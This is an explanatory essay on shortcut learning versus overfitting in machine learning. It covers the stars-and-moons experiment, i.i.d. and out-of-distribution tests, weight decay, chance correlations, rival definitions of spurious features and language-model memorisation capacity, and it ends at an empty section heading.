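# Why regularisation and large datasets remove overfitting features but leave shortcut features

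## Features, test sets and regularisation

A machine-learning model can do well on its training examples and still fail on new ones. One cause is overfitting, where the model relies on coincidences in its training examples. Another is shortcut learning, where the model relies on a regularity that holds in all data of the kind it learned from but not in the data it meets in use. The standard remedies are larger datasets and regularisation, a family of techniques that steer training towards some solutions over others. Both work well against overfitting but work against shortcuts only under particular conditions.

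### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The 4,000 training images were 200 by 200 pixels, and each showed a single shape, half of them stars and half moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network had three fully connected layers of 1,024 units, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it. After five passes through the images, it classified all of them correctly, and it also did well on new images with the same placement. When the researchers placed the shapes anywhere on the canvas, the network classified 51.0% of 2,000 such images correctly, about the same as guessing.

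One would also expect that figure from a network that uses only location, because about half of the scattered stars land in the quarters where stars used to be, and the other half land where moons used to be.

"Star" and "moon" are the *labels* in this task, the right answers that come with the images. A *feature* is any property of an input that a model can compute and use to predict the label, such as the object's outline, its position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). A *decision rule* turns an input into a predicted label. At least three different rules solve this training set, one using the outline, one the quarter the object is in, and one the pixel count. The quarter rule can be very simple. It gives every pixel in the two star quarters a weight of +1 and every pixel in the two moon quarters a weight of −1, adds up the weights of the white pixels,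 and predicts "star" if the total is positive.

Training is a search for weights like these. A *loss function* scores each prediction against the label, with a low score for a good prediction. Geirhos and colleagues used cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label, so that a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01. What the designers want is low loss on images in general, and Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, wrote down the usual formal version of that wish. Examples come independently from a fixed but unknown distribution $P$, the *training distribution*, and the goal is to find weights $w$ with a small expected loss

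$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(y,f_w(x))\big],$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its label, $f_w(x)$ the model's prediction and $L$ the loss. Nobody can compute $R$, because nobody knows $P$. What people have is the *training set*, $n$ examples with their labels, and so they minimise the average loss on those instead:

$$\hat R(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,f_w(x_i)\big).$$

This substitution is called *empirical risk minimisation* ("risk" is the statistical term for expected loss). The training set is easy to confuse with the training distribution, and the difference will matter a great deal later. The training set is the 4,000 images, while the training distribution is the program that generated them, which draws a shape in one of two permitted quarters and could produce four million more images.

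Classifying by outline and classifying by quarter both give every training image the right label, so both can bring $\hat R$ down to almost nothing. Both do the same for $R$, since the placement pattern is part of $P$. In *Shortcuts*, a popular account of the experiment in The Gradient, Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis (2020) concluded that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer one over the other. That is right about the data, but the network did end up using location, so something besides the data must have favoured it. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the same kind of images, and it scored 100% even with the shapes scattered. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, and this one then averaged the filters' responses over all positions, which throws away most of the information about where the object was. Since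 the images and the loss were the same in both cases, the different results came from the architecture.

### Two kinds of test

An *i.i.d. test* (for "independent and identically distributed") evaluates a model on new examples drawn independently from the training distribution. The usual way to create one is to shuffle a dataset, set part of it aside for testing, and train on the rest. Because the split is random, the dataset's regularities appear in both the training and test sets.

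Testing on examples drawn at random from the same dataset works very well for many purposes. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, explains that the average loss on the test examples is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss if those examples come from the distribution of interest. A network that had only stored the pixels of 4,000 images would do badly on this test. But a network that classifies a shape by which quarter of the image it is in gets a perfect score, and so does one that counts pixels. Reshuffling the data doesn't help, because no star in the dataset is in the top left, so no random selection from it will include one there.

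An *o.o.d. test* ("out of distribution") uses examples from a different distribution than the training set, such as the scattered stars and moons. Geirhos and colleagues classify features as uninformative, overfitting, shortcut or intended by how well rules based on them perform on the training set and on i.i.d. and o.o.d. tests.

Splitting a single dataset non-randomly can sometimes produce an o.o.d. test. Suppose a model trains only on the images with the object in the top half of the canvas and is tested on the others. In the training images, stars are on the right and moons are on the left, while in the held-out images the positions are reversed. A left-right rule that fits the training images perfectly therefore gets every held-out image wrong.

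Scores on real data do tend to fall when the test set isn't a random split. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with newly collected text from similar sources on seven language tasks. One task was to spot whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. A classifier built on the language model BERT made about 80% fewer errors than guessing would on a random split, and 45% fewer on the new text. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) reports that random splitting is still the default. Larson and Shah fine-tuned a document classifier on splits of a collection of 400,000 scanned pages. It scored 94.9% on a random split and 14.9 points lower when they held out whole clusters of similar pages. The drop shows how much a random split can hide, even in a large dataset, but it doesn't prove that the classifier used a shortcut,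 since the held-out pages may just have been unfamiliar.

A good o.o.d. score does not show that a model is free of shortcuts, because an o.o.d. test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the link between that feature and the label. Larson and Shah split a set of film-review sentences so that a classifier could tell the training side from the test side almost perfectly, yet accuracy on the actual task didn't change. The two sides differed mainly in sentence length, and the model was about equally accurate on short and long sentences. In question answering, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) reports that o.o.d. datasets differ greatly in how well they reveal a model's shortcuts. Similarly, the convolutional network's perfect score on scattered shapes does not establish that it used their outlines. The scattered moons were still smaller than the scattered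 stars, so counting pixels would have worked just as well, and averaging filter responses over the canvas is a reasonable way to count them. Ruling this out would require randomising the sizes too.

The most informative o.o.d. tests therefore put the suspected shortcut in conflict with the intended feature. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robot controllers that take in camera images and a written instruction. In training, instruction A always comes with visual cue A, and instruction B with cue B. The test swaps the cues and measures the share of episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. The stars and moons test used essentially the same design six years earlier, with far smaller models.

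### Regularisation

*Regularisation* is anything in training that favours some solutions over others for reasons other than their fit to the data. Textbooks tend to define it by its purpose. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers, 2017) counts any supplementary technique that aims at better results on the test set, and its formal goal is low expected loss under the same distribution that supplied the training examples. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the term for techniques against overfitting, which it describes as "fitting closer to our training data than to the underlying distribution". Both definitions use the i.i.d. test as their standard.

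The oldest and plainest form is a penalty on large weights, which statisticians call the ridge penalty and people who train neural networks call *weight decay*. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,f_w(x_i)\big)+\lambda\sum_j w_j^2 .$$

The first term is the average loss from before. The second adds up the squares of all the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that sum counts. With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary empirical risk minimisation. With a very large $\lambda$ the weights all end up near zero and the model almost ignores its input. For values in between, a weight can grow only if this lowers the average loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Vapnik showed that for a convex loss (one without separate valleys), minimising the formula amounts to minimising the average loss under a cap on the overall size of the weights, and a larger $\lambda$ means a lower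 cap.

The word "decay" describes what happens during training. In the version that Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, give for AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, each step first adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and then subtracts a small fraction of every weight from itself. The fraction is the step size times $\lambda$. With a step size of 0.001 and $\lambda=0.1$, the usual default for language models, each weight loses one ten-thousandth of its value per step unless the loss pushes it back up. (Because AdamW keeps the two operations separate, the result is a close relative of the ridge solution and not exactly the same thing.)

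Several other techniques do related work:

- Early stopping halts training before the model has fitted the examples as closely as it could. For linear models with squared loss it is nearly the same thing as a ridge penalty: Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that an idealised gradient descent stopped at time $1/\lambda$ has at most 1.69 times the expected error of ridge regression with strength $\lambda$.
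- Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that the network cannot lean too heavily on any one of them.
- Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, for instance shifted or rotated images, under their original labels.
- Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights, has preferences of its own even without any penalty: among the many solutions that fit the examples it tends to arrive at simple ones.

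Regularisation methods differ in how much knowledge of the task they build in. Augmenting the data by moving the stars and moons around at random would destroy the location shortcut, but only because the person doing it already knew that location shouldn't matter. The convolutional network's architecture, which also counts as regularisation on the broad definition, builds in similar knowledge. A penalty on squared weights builds in none, since it is the same for a weight of a given size whether that weight helps to trace the outline of a star or to detect something white in the top right corner. A general preference for simplicity is no safer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states this formally: a short rule that fits the training data comes with a good guarantee on data from the same distribution, but on other data the shortest fitting rule may be the shortcut.

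The average loss on the training examples can't be used to choose $\lambda$, because it is always lowest with no penalty. The usual procedure is to train the model with several values, measure the loss of each version on a *validation set* of examples that come from the training distribution but were not used for training, and keep the value with the lowest loss. Han and colleagues did this for five groups of language models and got best values between 0.1 and 1.0. They then trained the models further on new tasks, and in four of the five groups a larger value than the one chosen by validation gave the best final results, so the best value depends on what one measures. For the stars and moons, an ordinary validation set would contain the same placement pattern as the training set. Even if some value of $\lambda$ made the network use outline instead of location, that change would not lower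 the validation loss.

None of this makes the two remedies weak at their proper job. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of language models, many of them on several passes over the same text, and measured how much the repetition raised the loss on held-out text. The simplest formula that described their results well puts the damage at

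$$c\cdot r\cdot\frac{N}{U},$$

where $r$ is the number of extra passes, $N$ the number of weights in the model, $U$ the amount of distinct text and $c$ a constant that they fitted to the results. At a given model size and number of passes, twice as much distinct text halves the damage. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut $c$ by about 70%. Both remedies appear in one short expression, and both plainly narrow the gap between training and i.i.d. test performance.

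No term in that expression deals with a network that classifies by location. Geirhos and colleagues observed in 2020 that opportunities for shortcuts "rarely disappear by adding more data". A fully connected network can have a large training set, a carefully tuned $\lambda$ and a perfect i.i.d. score, and still perform at chance when the stars appear in different places. To the designers, a rule based on which quarter of the image a star is in is as much a mistake as one based on a chance arrangement of pixels in a few training images. Why do more data and a penalty on the weights remove the rule based on chance pixels but so often leave the one based on location?

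## Uninformative, overfitting, shortcut and intended features

A rule that uses chance pixels and a rule that uses location both fit the training images, but they fail at different stages of testing. To capture this difference, Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets, each with a stricter requirement than the set that contains it.

The outermost set contains every possible rule. One rule predicts "star" whenever an image contains a white pixel. Every image does, so this rule labels all the moons as stars and gets half of the training set wrong. It uses an *uninformative feature*, and requiring rules to fit the training set removes all rules of this kind. Some rules fit the training set by coincidence. They use *overfitting features*, and an i.i.d. test removes them. The outline, quarter and pixel-count rules fit the training set and pass the i.i.d. test. Scattering the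 shapes removes the quarter rule and randomising their sizes removes the pixel-count rule, so location and size are *shortcut features*. Rules in the innermost set also pass these o.o.d. tests. They use the *intended feature*, which papers also call the core or stable feature. In this example, it is the outline.

### Three associations

Passing a test is a property of a whole rule. For a single feature, one can ask instead whether it has an association with the label, and where. Write $A$ for the feature and $Y$ for the label. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses about the simplest criterion there is, which is that some value $a$ of the feature changes the probability of some label $y$:

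$$P(Y=y\mid A=a)\neq P(Y=y).$$

These probabilities can refer to the training set, where they are frequencies, to the training distribution, or to the inputs the model receives in deployment.

| Kind of feature | Association in the training set | Association in the training distribution | Association in deployment | Test that exposes it | Example from the stars and moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
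| Uninformative | no | no | no | accuracy on the training examples | the image contains a white pixel |
| Overfitting | yes | no | no | i.i.d. test | a speck of noise on one particular pixel |
| Shortcut | yes | yes | no, or reversed | o.o.d. test that breaks its link with the label | the quarter the shape is in |
| Intended | yes | yes | yes | none, it passes them all | the outline |

In this table, "No" means no useful association, because almost every feature has some slight association in a finite set of examples. Other combinations are also possible. For example, a rare but useful feature may have an association in the distribution but not in a small training set, in which case the model cannot learn it.

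According to the table, an overfitting feature doesn't really predict anything. Suppose a faulty camera had added white specks to the 4,000 training images at random, so that each of the 40,000 pixels had a speck in exactly seven of them. For any one pixel, the chance that its seven images all show the same shape is $2\times(1/2)^7=1/64$. About 625 pixels would therefore seem to predict the shape perfectly whenever they had a speck. In another 4,000 images from the same camera, about 625 pixels would again seem to do so, but they would mostly be different pixels, while the stars would still be in their two quarters. An overfitting feature is therefore specific to one training set, whereas a shortcut feature is defined relative to a training distribution and a deployment, and will appear in any training set of reasonable size.

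Many real features combine a pattern that holds in general with a coincidence of the training set. Suppose 60% of all reviews containing a certain word are positive, but the training set has only five such reviews and all five are positive. The word is weak evidence that a review is positive, and a model that treats it as proof overfits by the difference between 60% and 100%.

### Four hard cases

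Take a word that appears in three film reviews of a training set, all of them positive. If the set has as many negative reviews as positive ones, a quarter of the words that appear three times will be this one-sided by chance. The word could be an overfitting feature, a shortcut or an intended feature, and the three reviews can't settle which. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, apply a standard significance test to this situation:

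$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word appears, $\hat p$ the share of those appearances in one class, and $p_0$ the share to expect if the word carried no information. With two equal classes, a word that appears three times, always in the same class, has $z\approx1.7$. Gardner and colleagues wanted at most a 1% chance of any false positives across a vocabulary of 28,000 words, which requires a threshold near $z=5$. A word that appears only in positive reviews needs about 25 appearances to reach that threshold, and a word that is positive 60% of the time needs more than 600. Ranking words by strength of correlation alone would put those that appear once at the top. Given enough appearances, the test thus separates overfitting features from the rest fairly well, but it cannot distinguish shortcuts from intended features, since both have a real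 association with the class in the training distribution.

Duplicates cause a different problem by letting overfitting features pass a test meant to catch them. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs, for test images with a near-copy in the training set. They found near-copies for 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100. A standard network misclassified 0% and 2.9% of these images, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% of the full test sets. A model can get a copied image right through *memorisation*, which means fitting the training image using details peculiar to it.

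Some test sets still contain copies of training examples. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited collections of malicious programs converted to grey-scale images, usually with one byte per pixel. One collection had been cleared of repeated files, but 14.9% of its test images were still identical to a training image, because different files can contain the same code. When Larson and Leach retrained classifiers on splits without copies, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of seven collections and did not change significantly on the other two. Models gain more from duplicates when they are better at storing single examples. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared six algorithms on up to 2,047 datasets with 5% duplication. The average rise in score, divided by its spread across datasets, was 0.29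 for naive Bayes, a very simple probability model, and 0.92 for a nearest-neighbour method, which keeps the whole training set.

The source of the copies matters. If someone accidentally collected the same photograph twice, new photographs will not include it, so the test score is too high. But new malware is often old malware in new packaging, so copies belong to the training distribution. A properly drawn i.i.d. test set contains them, and recognising a known program is a feature that works there. The same feature is a shortcut for a user who cares about programs that nobody has seen before.

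A hospital marker on X-ray scans is the standard example of a feature whose category depends on the conditions where the model is used. Suppose a third of the scans from one hospital show pneumonia, compared with one in a hundred from another, and a metal token on each scan identifies the hospital. The token is informative about the label as long as the model is used only at these two hospitals and the rates hold. At a third hospital, it is uninformative or misleading. The table's deployment column then changes from "yes" to "no", although the training scans and the model are the same. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that people object to the token on four grounds: it is irrelevant to the lungs, it fails elsewhere, a doctor would not use it, and it could hurt patients. Keeping the model at the original two hospitals addresses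 only the objection that the token fails elsewhere.

Texture is the hardest of these cases to classify. Most pictures of cats show fur, so the texture of fur predicts "cat" throughout the training distribution, but it fails on artificial images that combine the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) concluded from such images that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, favour texture over shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed out the texture with a filter, but only 28% after they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local outlines. They concluded that these networks depend mainly on local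 shape. However, their own measurements show that this kind of filter leaves about half of the fine detail, so the test may understate the role of texture.

The older test also has problems. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had convolutional networks classify the mixed images using their full set of labels. On average, the networks predicted the shape's class 4% of the time and the texture's class 21% of the time, so most predictions matched neither.

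Whether texture is a shortcut feature depends on the class, and is a separate question from whether networks use it. Kim and colleagues give honeycomb and brain coral as examples of classes with a characteristic texture. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for aerial images depend on texture much more than networks for ordinary photographs, probably because classes such as fields and residential areas largely are textures. Texture is an intended feature for those classes. It is at least partly an intended feature for cats too, since Geirhos and colleagues call texture an important attribute of an object and say the mistake is to treat it as the whole definition.

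### Intentions and shifts

One objection to this scheme is that whether a feature is "intended" depends on the designer's purpose, not on the data. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, give the example of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, where most waterbirds appear in front of water. If the task is to classify the birds by their own characteristics, the background is a shortcut. If the task is to classify the birds in the same pictures by habitat, the background becomes the intended feature and the bird's appearance becomes the shortcut. Gardner and colleagues give a similar example with the word "amazing", which is useful for sorting film reviews but a distraction when testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

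Bell and Wang read 287 papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious, and found little agreement. A paper could give several reasons. Failure to generalise came up in 126 papers, irrelevance to the task in 104, harm in 80, and difference from what a human would do in 53. Only 12 used a causal criterion. Even the comparison with humans can be a poor criterion, since in medicine the designers may want a model that notices things doctors miss.

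The objection is right, but it applies only to the boundary between shortcut and intended features. If a feature is associated with the label in the training distribution, the designer's intentions decide which of the two it is. They can't make a chance speck a useful feature, because the speck doesn't help predict the labels of new images. Neither large datasets nor regularisation takes these intentions into account, because the average loss and the weight penalty depend only on the examples and the weights.

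A related complaint is that no rule works under every conceivable change, so every feature is a shortcut if the deployment column includes all changes. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify which distributions a model should generalise to. The remedy is to name the deployment distributions, which makes a feature's kind a matter of fact again.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of shortcut features. Its model takes measurements of a mathematical function and predicts which of two search algorithms will find the lower point on it. Stretching the scale of the function's values unevenly, while keeping their order, changes many of the measurements but doesn't affect either algorithm, because both use only the order. Predictions were scored by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always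 guessing the average. With all the measurements, the model scored 0.85 on the original functions and 0.23 on stretched ones. With only the measurements that stretching doesn't change, it scored 0.45 on both. The extra measurements are worth keeping if the model will only be used on functions like the original ones, but they are shortcuts if it will be used on stretched functions, where they lower the score from 0.45 to 0.23.

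### Rival definitions

Several papers have tried to turn all this into a formal definition, and their definitions disagree about quite simple cases.

Steinmann and colleagues start from a list of relevant features. Any other input feature that correlates with the label is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on one. The definition does not refer to deployment. They divide spurious correlations into those that exist in the world, such as waterbirds near water, and those that come from "sampling", such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. "Sampling" here means a biased way of collecting pictures, so a million more pictures collected the same way would have the same signature problem. They assume there are no chance errors from drawing a finite dataset, so their scheme does not include overfitting features.

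A causal definition instead classifies a feature by whether it has any bearing on the right answer. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, the paper on robot controllers, a visual cue is a shortcut if it correlates with the task in training and has no causal relevance to the desired action, but the controller follows it anyway. This definition works when the designers know the causes. But a feature can be dependable without a causal link. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but one could predict either from the other for years.

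Tanaka and colleagues use a conditional definition. They split the input into a core part and a remainder, and call the remainder spurious if two things hold:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{in training:} && z_{\text{spurious}}\not\perp y\mid z_{\text{core}},\\
&\text{in deployment:} && z_{\text{spurious}}\perp y\mid z_{\text{core}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". A feature is spurious if, once the core feature is known, it still helps to predict the label in training but not in deployment. In the stars and moons example, the outline fully determines the label, so location adds no information about the label even in training. Location is therefore not spurious by this definition, even though the fully connected network depended on it and failed without it.

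An intended feature is *sufficient* if, in the training distribution, the shortcut adds no information about the label once the intended feature is known. A model can then stop using the shortcut without losing accuracy on an i.i.d. test. If no intended feature is sufficient, removing the shortcut reduces performance, as it did when Tanaka and colleagues' model fell from 0.85 to 0.45 on the original functions.

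Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that a feature can be a shortcut only in comparison with another feature, and only for a given model. To compare features $\alpha$ and $\beta$, they look at pairs of inputs on which the two disagree. Over the pairs that differ in $\alpha$ and match in $\beta$, they compute

$$S_\alpha=\Pr[\text{same prediction}]-\Pr[\text{same label}],$$

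and $S_\beta$ is the same quantity over the pairs that differ in $\beta$ and match in $\alpha$. If $S_\alpha<S_\beta$, then $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$, and the size of the bias is $(S_\beta-S_\alpha)/2$.

Let $\alpha$ be location and $\beta$ be outline, and suppose a network classifies only by location. Two stars, one in a star quarter and one in a moon quarter, have the same label but get different predictions, so $S_\alpha=0-1=-1$. A star and a moon in the same quarter have different labels but get the same prediction, so $S_\beta=1-0=1$. The bias is 1, the maximum. For a network that classifies only by outline, both quantities are 0 and there is no bias. The original training distribution contains no such pairs, so computing the bias requires images from outside it, as an o.o.d. test does.

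The definitions give different verdicts on three familiar features:

| Definition | Location of the stars and moons | Hospital marker, if the model stays | Outline of the stars and moons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues: fails on the o.o.d. tests that matter | shortcut | not a shortcut | not a shortcut |
| Steinmann and colleagues: not on the list of relevant features, and the model uses it | shortcut | shortcut, if only the lungs are relevant | not a shortcut |
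| *When Listening Becomes Easier*: no causal relevance, and the model uses it | shortcut | shortcut | not a shortcut |
| Tanaka and colleagues: adds to the core feature in training only | not spurious | not spurious | not spurious |
| *UNMASK*: any association in the training data | artifact | artifact | artifact |
| Li and colleagues: wins over another feature where the two conflict | shortcut for a network that follows it | depends on the model | never a shortcut |

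The broad criterion in *UNMASK* makes more sense as a first step that lists candidate shortcut features, followed by a separate analysis of which ones the model relies on. Keeping the steps apart is sensible under any definition, because the data can contain a shortcut feature that a given model doesn't use.

Li and colleagues also prove two theorems about core features, which they define as features that always match the true label. The first is that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to any feature. The second is that if a core feature exists, every model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to it. The second theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because in a two-class task their definition allows any two-valued property of the input as a feature, including the model's own prediction. That prediction disagrees with the core feature exactly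 where the model makes a mistake, so it normally counts as a shortcut, even when the model is a network that has memorised random specks. This is too broad for comparing remedies, since the specks lose their association with the label as the training set grows, while the location of the stars does not.

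## Why more data removes overfitting features

A speck of noise predicts "star" only by chance, and the probability of such a match falls quickly as the training set grows. If a yes/no feature is as unrelated to the label as a fair coin toss, the chance that it matches the label on all $n$ training examples is $2^{-n}$.

An irrelevant feature that has a one-half chance of matching each label has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting 10 examples. A model can compute an enormous number of features from an image or a paragraph, so some irrelevant ones are likely to fit a small dataset by chance. Among a million irrelevant features, on average about 977 would fit 10 examples, about one would fit 20, and about 0.000001 would fit 40. Each new example halves, on average, the number of irrelevant features that still fit.

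The same thing happens to the specks from the faulty camera. With 8,000 images instead of 4,000, each pixel would have fourteen specks instead of seven. The chance that all fourteen fall on the same shape is 1 in 8,192, so only about five pixels would look like perfect predictors, down from about 625.

### Weaker coincidences

A feature doesn't have to match every label to cause overfitting, because even a weak correlation lets a model lower its training loss a little. Chance correlations shrink as the dataset grows. If a feature is unrelated to the label and both are written as +1 or −1, their correlation in the training set is roughly the average of $n$ products, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. This average is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ from zero, which is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.001 for a million.

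A model can pick the best of many features, so the largest chance correlation matters more than the typical one. The probability that a given irrelevant feature has a correlation beyond $t/\sqrt n$ falls off roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among $p$ independent features, the expected number beyond that point is therefore about $p\,e^{-t^2/2}$, which drops to one when $t=\sqrt{2\ln p}$. This gives

$$r_{\max}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}}.$$

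With $p=10{,}000$ features, the largest chance correlation is about 0.43 for 100 examples and 0.004 for a million. The number of features has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. With a million examples, going from 10,000 features to a trillion raises the largest chance correlation only from 0.004 to 0.007.

The formula slightly overestimates the largest chance correlation. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derived its distribution, and their more exact version gives about 0.40 instead of 0.43. They applied the theory to data on 90 people, with the activity of one gene as the label and 47,292 other gene measurements as features. If those measurements were independent of each other and of the label, the best of them would still have a correlation of about 0.46 with the label. A standard selection method picked 25 measurements that together reached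 a correlation of 0.92, and Fan, Shao and Zhou ask whether even a fit that good is better than chance.

Combinations of irrelevant features can fit the labels by chance more closely than single features can. Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, simulated 60 examples with 6,400 unrelated variables and found that the best combination of four could match a fifth almost perfectly. A linear model that uses all $p$ irrelevant features at once explains about $p/n$ of the variation in the labels of $n$ examples. With 10,000 features, it fits 10,000 examples exactly but explains only 1% of the variation in a million. So when a model adjusts many weights together, the number of examples has to be large compared with the number of weights, not just its logarithm.

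More data makes overfitting features uninformative because they depend on chance correlations, which shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. A correlation of 0.3 that exists in the training distribution, such as one behind a shortcut, stays near 0.3 however many examples one collects.

### How much a model can store

Neural networks can also fit training examples one at a time, without using any feature that many examples share. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, cites a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet with completely random labels. The classifiers still got over 90% of the training labels right. Nothing in such a dataset predicts the labels of new images, so the classifiers could only have got the training labels right by memorising them.

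Training on more than a million images did not prevent memorisation, because labels carry little information. Picking one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, so the labels for the whole dataset total roughly 13 million bits, and the image networks of the time had tens of millions of weights. The experiment showed that these networks had enough capacity to memorise a large dataset, but not how much they memorise when the labels follow a real pattern they can learn.

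In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this for language models. They separate *unintended memorisation*, the information a model holds about its particular training set, from *generalisation*, the information it holds about the process that generated the data. Their example is a training text that asks for $2^{100}$ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that reproduces the answer may have stored it or calculated it by multiplying.

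To tell these apart, they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for the true distribution. A model that assigns a text the probability $q$ can compress it to about $-\log_2 q$ bits. The unintended memorisation of a text $x$ is the number of bits that the trained model saves compared with the reference:

$$\text{mem}_U(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\,p_{\text{reference}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}.$$

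If the reference model encodes a passage in 200 bits and the trained model encodes it in 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the trained model needs 200 bits or more, the measured memorisation is zero. A pattern found throughout the training distribution counts as generalisation by this measure, even if it is a shortcut, because a good reference model has learned it too.

In the first experiment, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, so there was nothing to generalise. Each string had 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), each picked at random from a list of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits of information and a string carried 704. The models had 100,000 to 20 million parameters, or weights, and were trained on sets of different sizes. They memorised small sets completely. Once a set was large enough, the amount they memorised stopped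 growing, and this ceiling is the model's *capacity*. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Across all the models, capacity was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits only raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The second experiment used web text without duplicates. As the training set grew, unintended memorisation rose until the model reached capacity, then fell. Loss on new text rose as the set approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to store what the texts have in common. However, part of the measured fall in memorisation comes from the choice of reference, a larger model trained on more text. Once the small model does worse than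 this reference on most passages, the formula gives it a low memorisation score.

Measurements that don't depend on the reference show the same trend. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training text from its first 32 tokens, but those trained on large datasets completed training texts about as often as new ones. Morris and colleagues also tried to recognise training texts by their lower loss, scoring the guesses on a scale where 50 means chance. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score was 96 with 19 million short training texts and 55 with 171 million, by which point the gap between training and i.i.d. test performance had almost closed.

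Their example of a real model is an 8-billion-parameter one from 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at around 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

$$8\times10^9\times3.6\ \text{bits}=28.8\times10^9\ \text{bits}=3.6\ \text{GB},$$

or about one two-thousandth of the text. Spread evenly, that leaves 0.002 bits per token, or 2 bits for a page of 1,000 tokens. (Fifteen trillion tokens of plain text would normally take up several times 7 terabytes, so the figure is closer to the size of compressed text, which is the right thing to compare with capacity.) A model in this position can't fit most pages through their peculiarities. It can afford to store a feature only if the feature helps on a great many pages.

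### How firm is the figure?

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the idea that a network's capacity grows in proportion to its number of parameters. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on up to 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". The width a network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so the number of facts it could store grew exponentially with its width.

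This sounds as if it could undermine the whole capacity argument, but I don't think "width" is the right thing to count here.

Each new entity also got its own row in the network's table of word vectors, and at the largest size that table held 99% of all parameters. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets of facts, with signs of levelling off. That is lower than 3.6 bits per parameter, but the amount of information stored is still roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

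They are more convincing on how much these estimates depend on training, citing an earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li that measured 2 bits per parameter when models saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the exact figure hardly matters, because the text is over 200 times larger than the model's weights. The weights take up about 32 GB at full precision, and no training method can make them hold more than that.

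### Memorising also takes time

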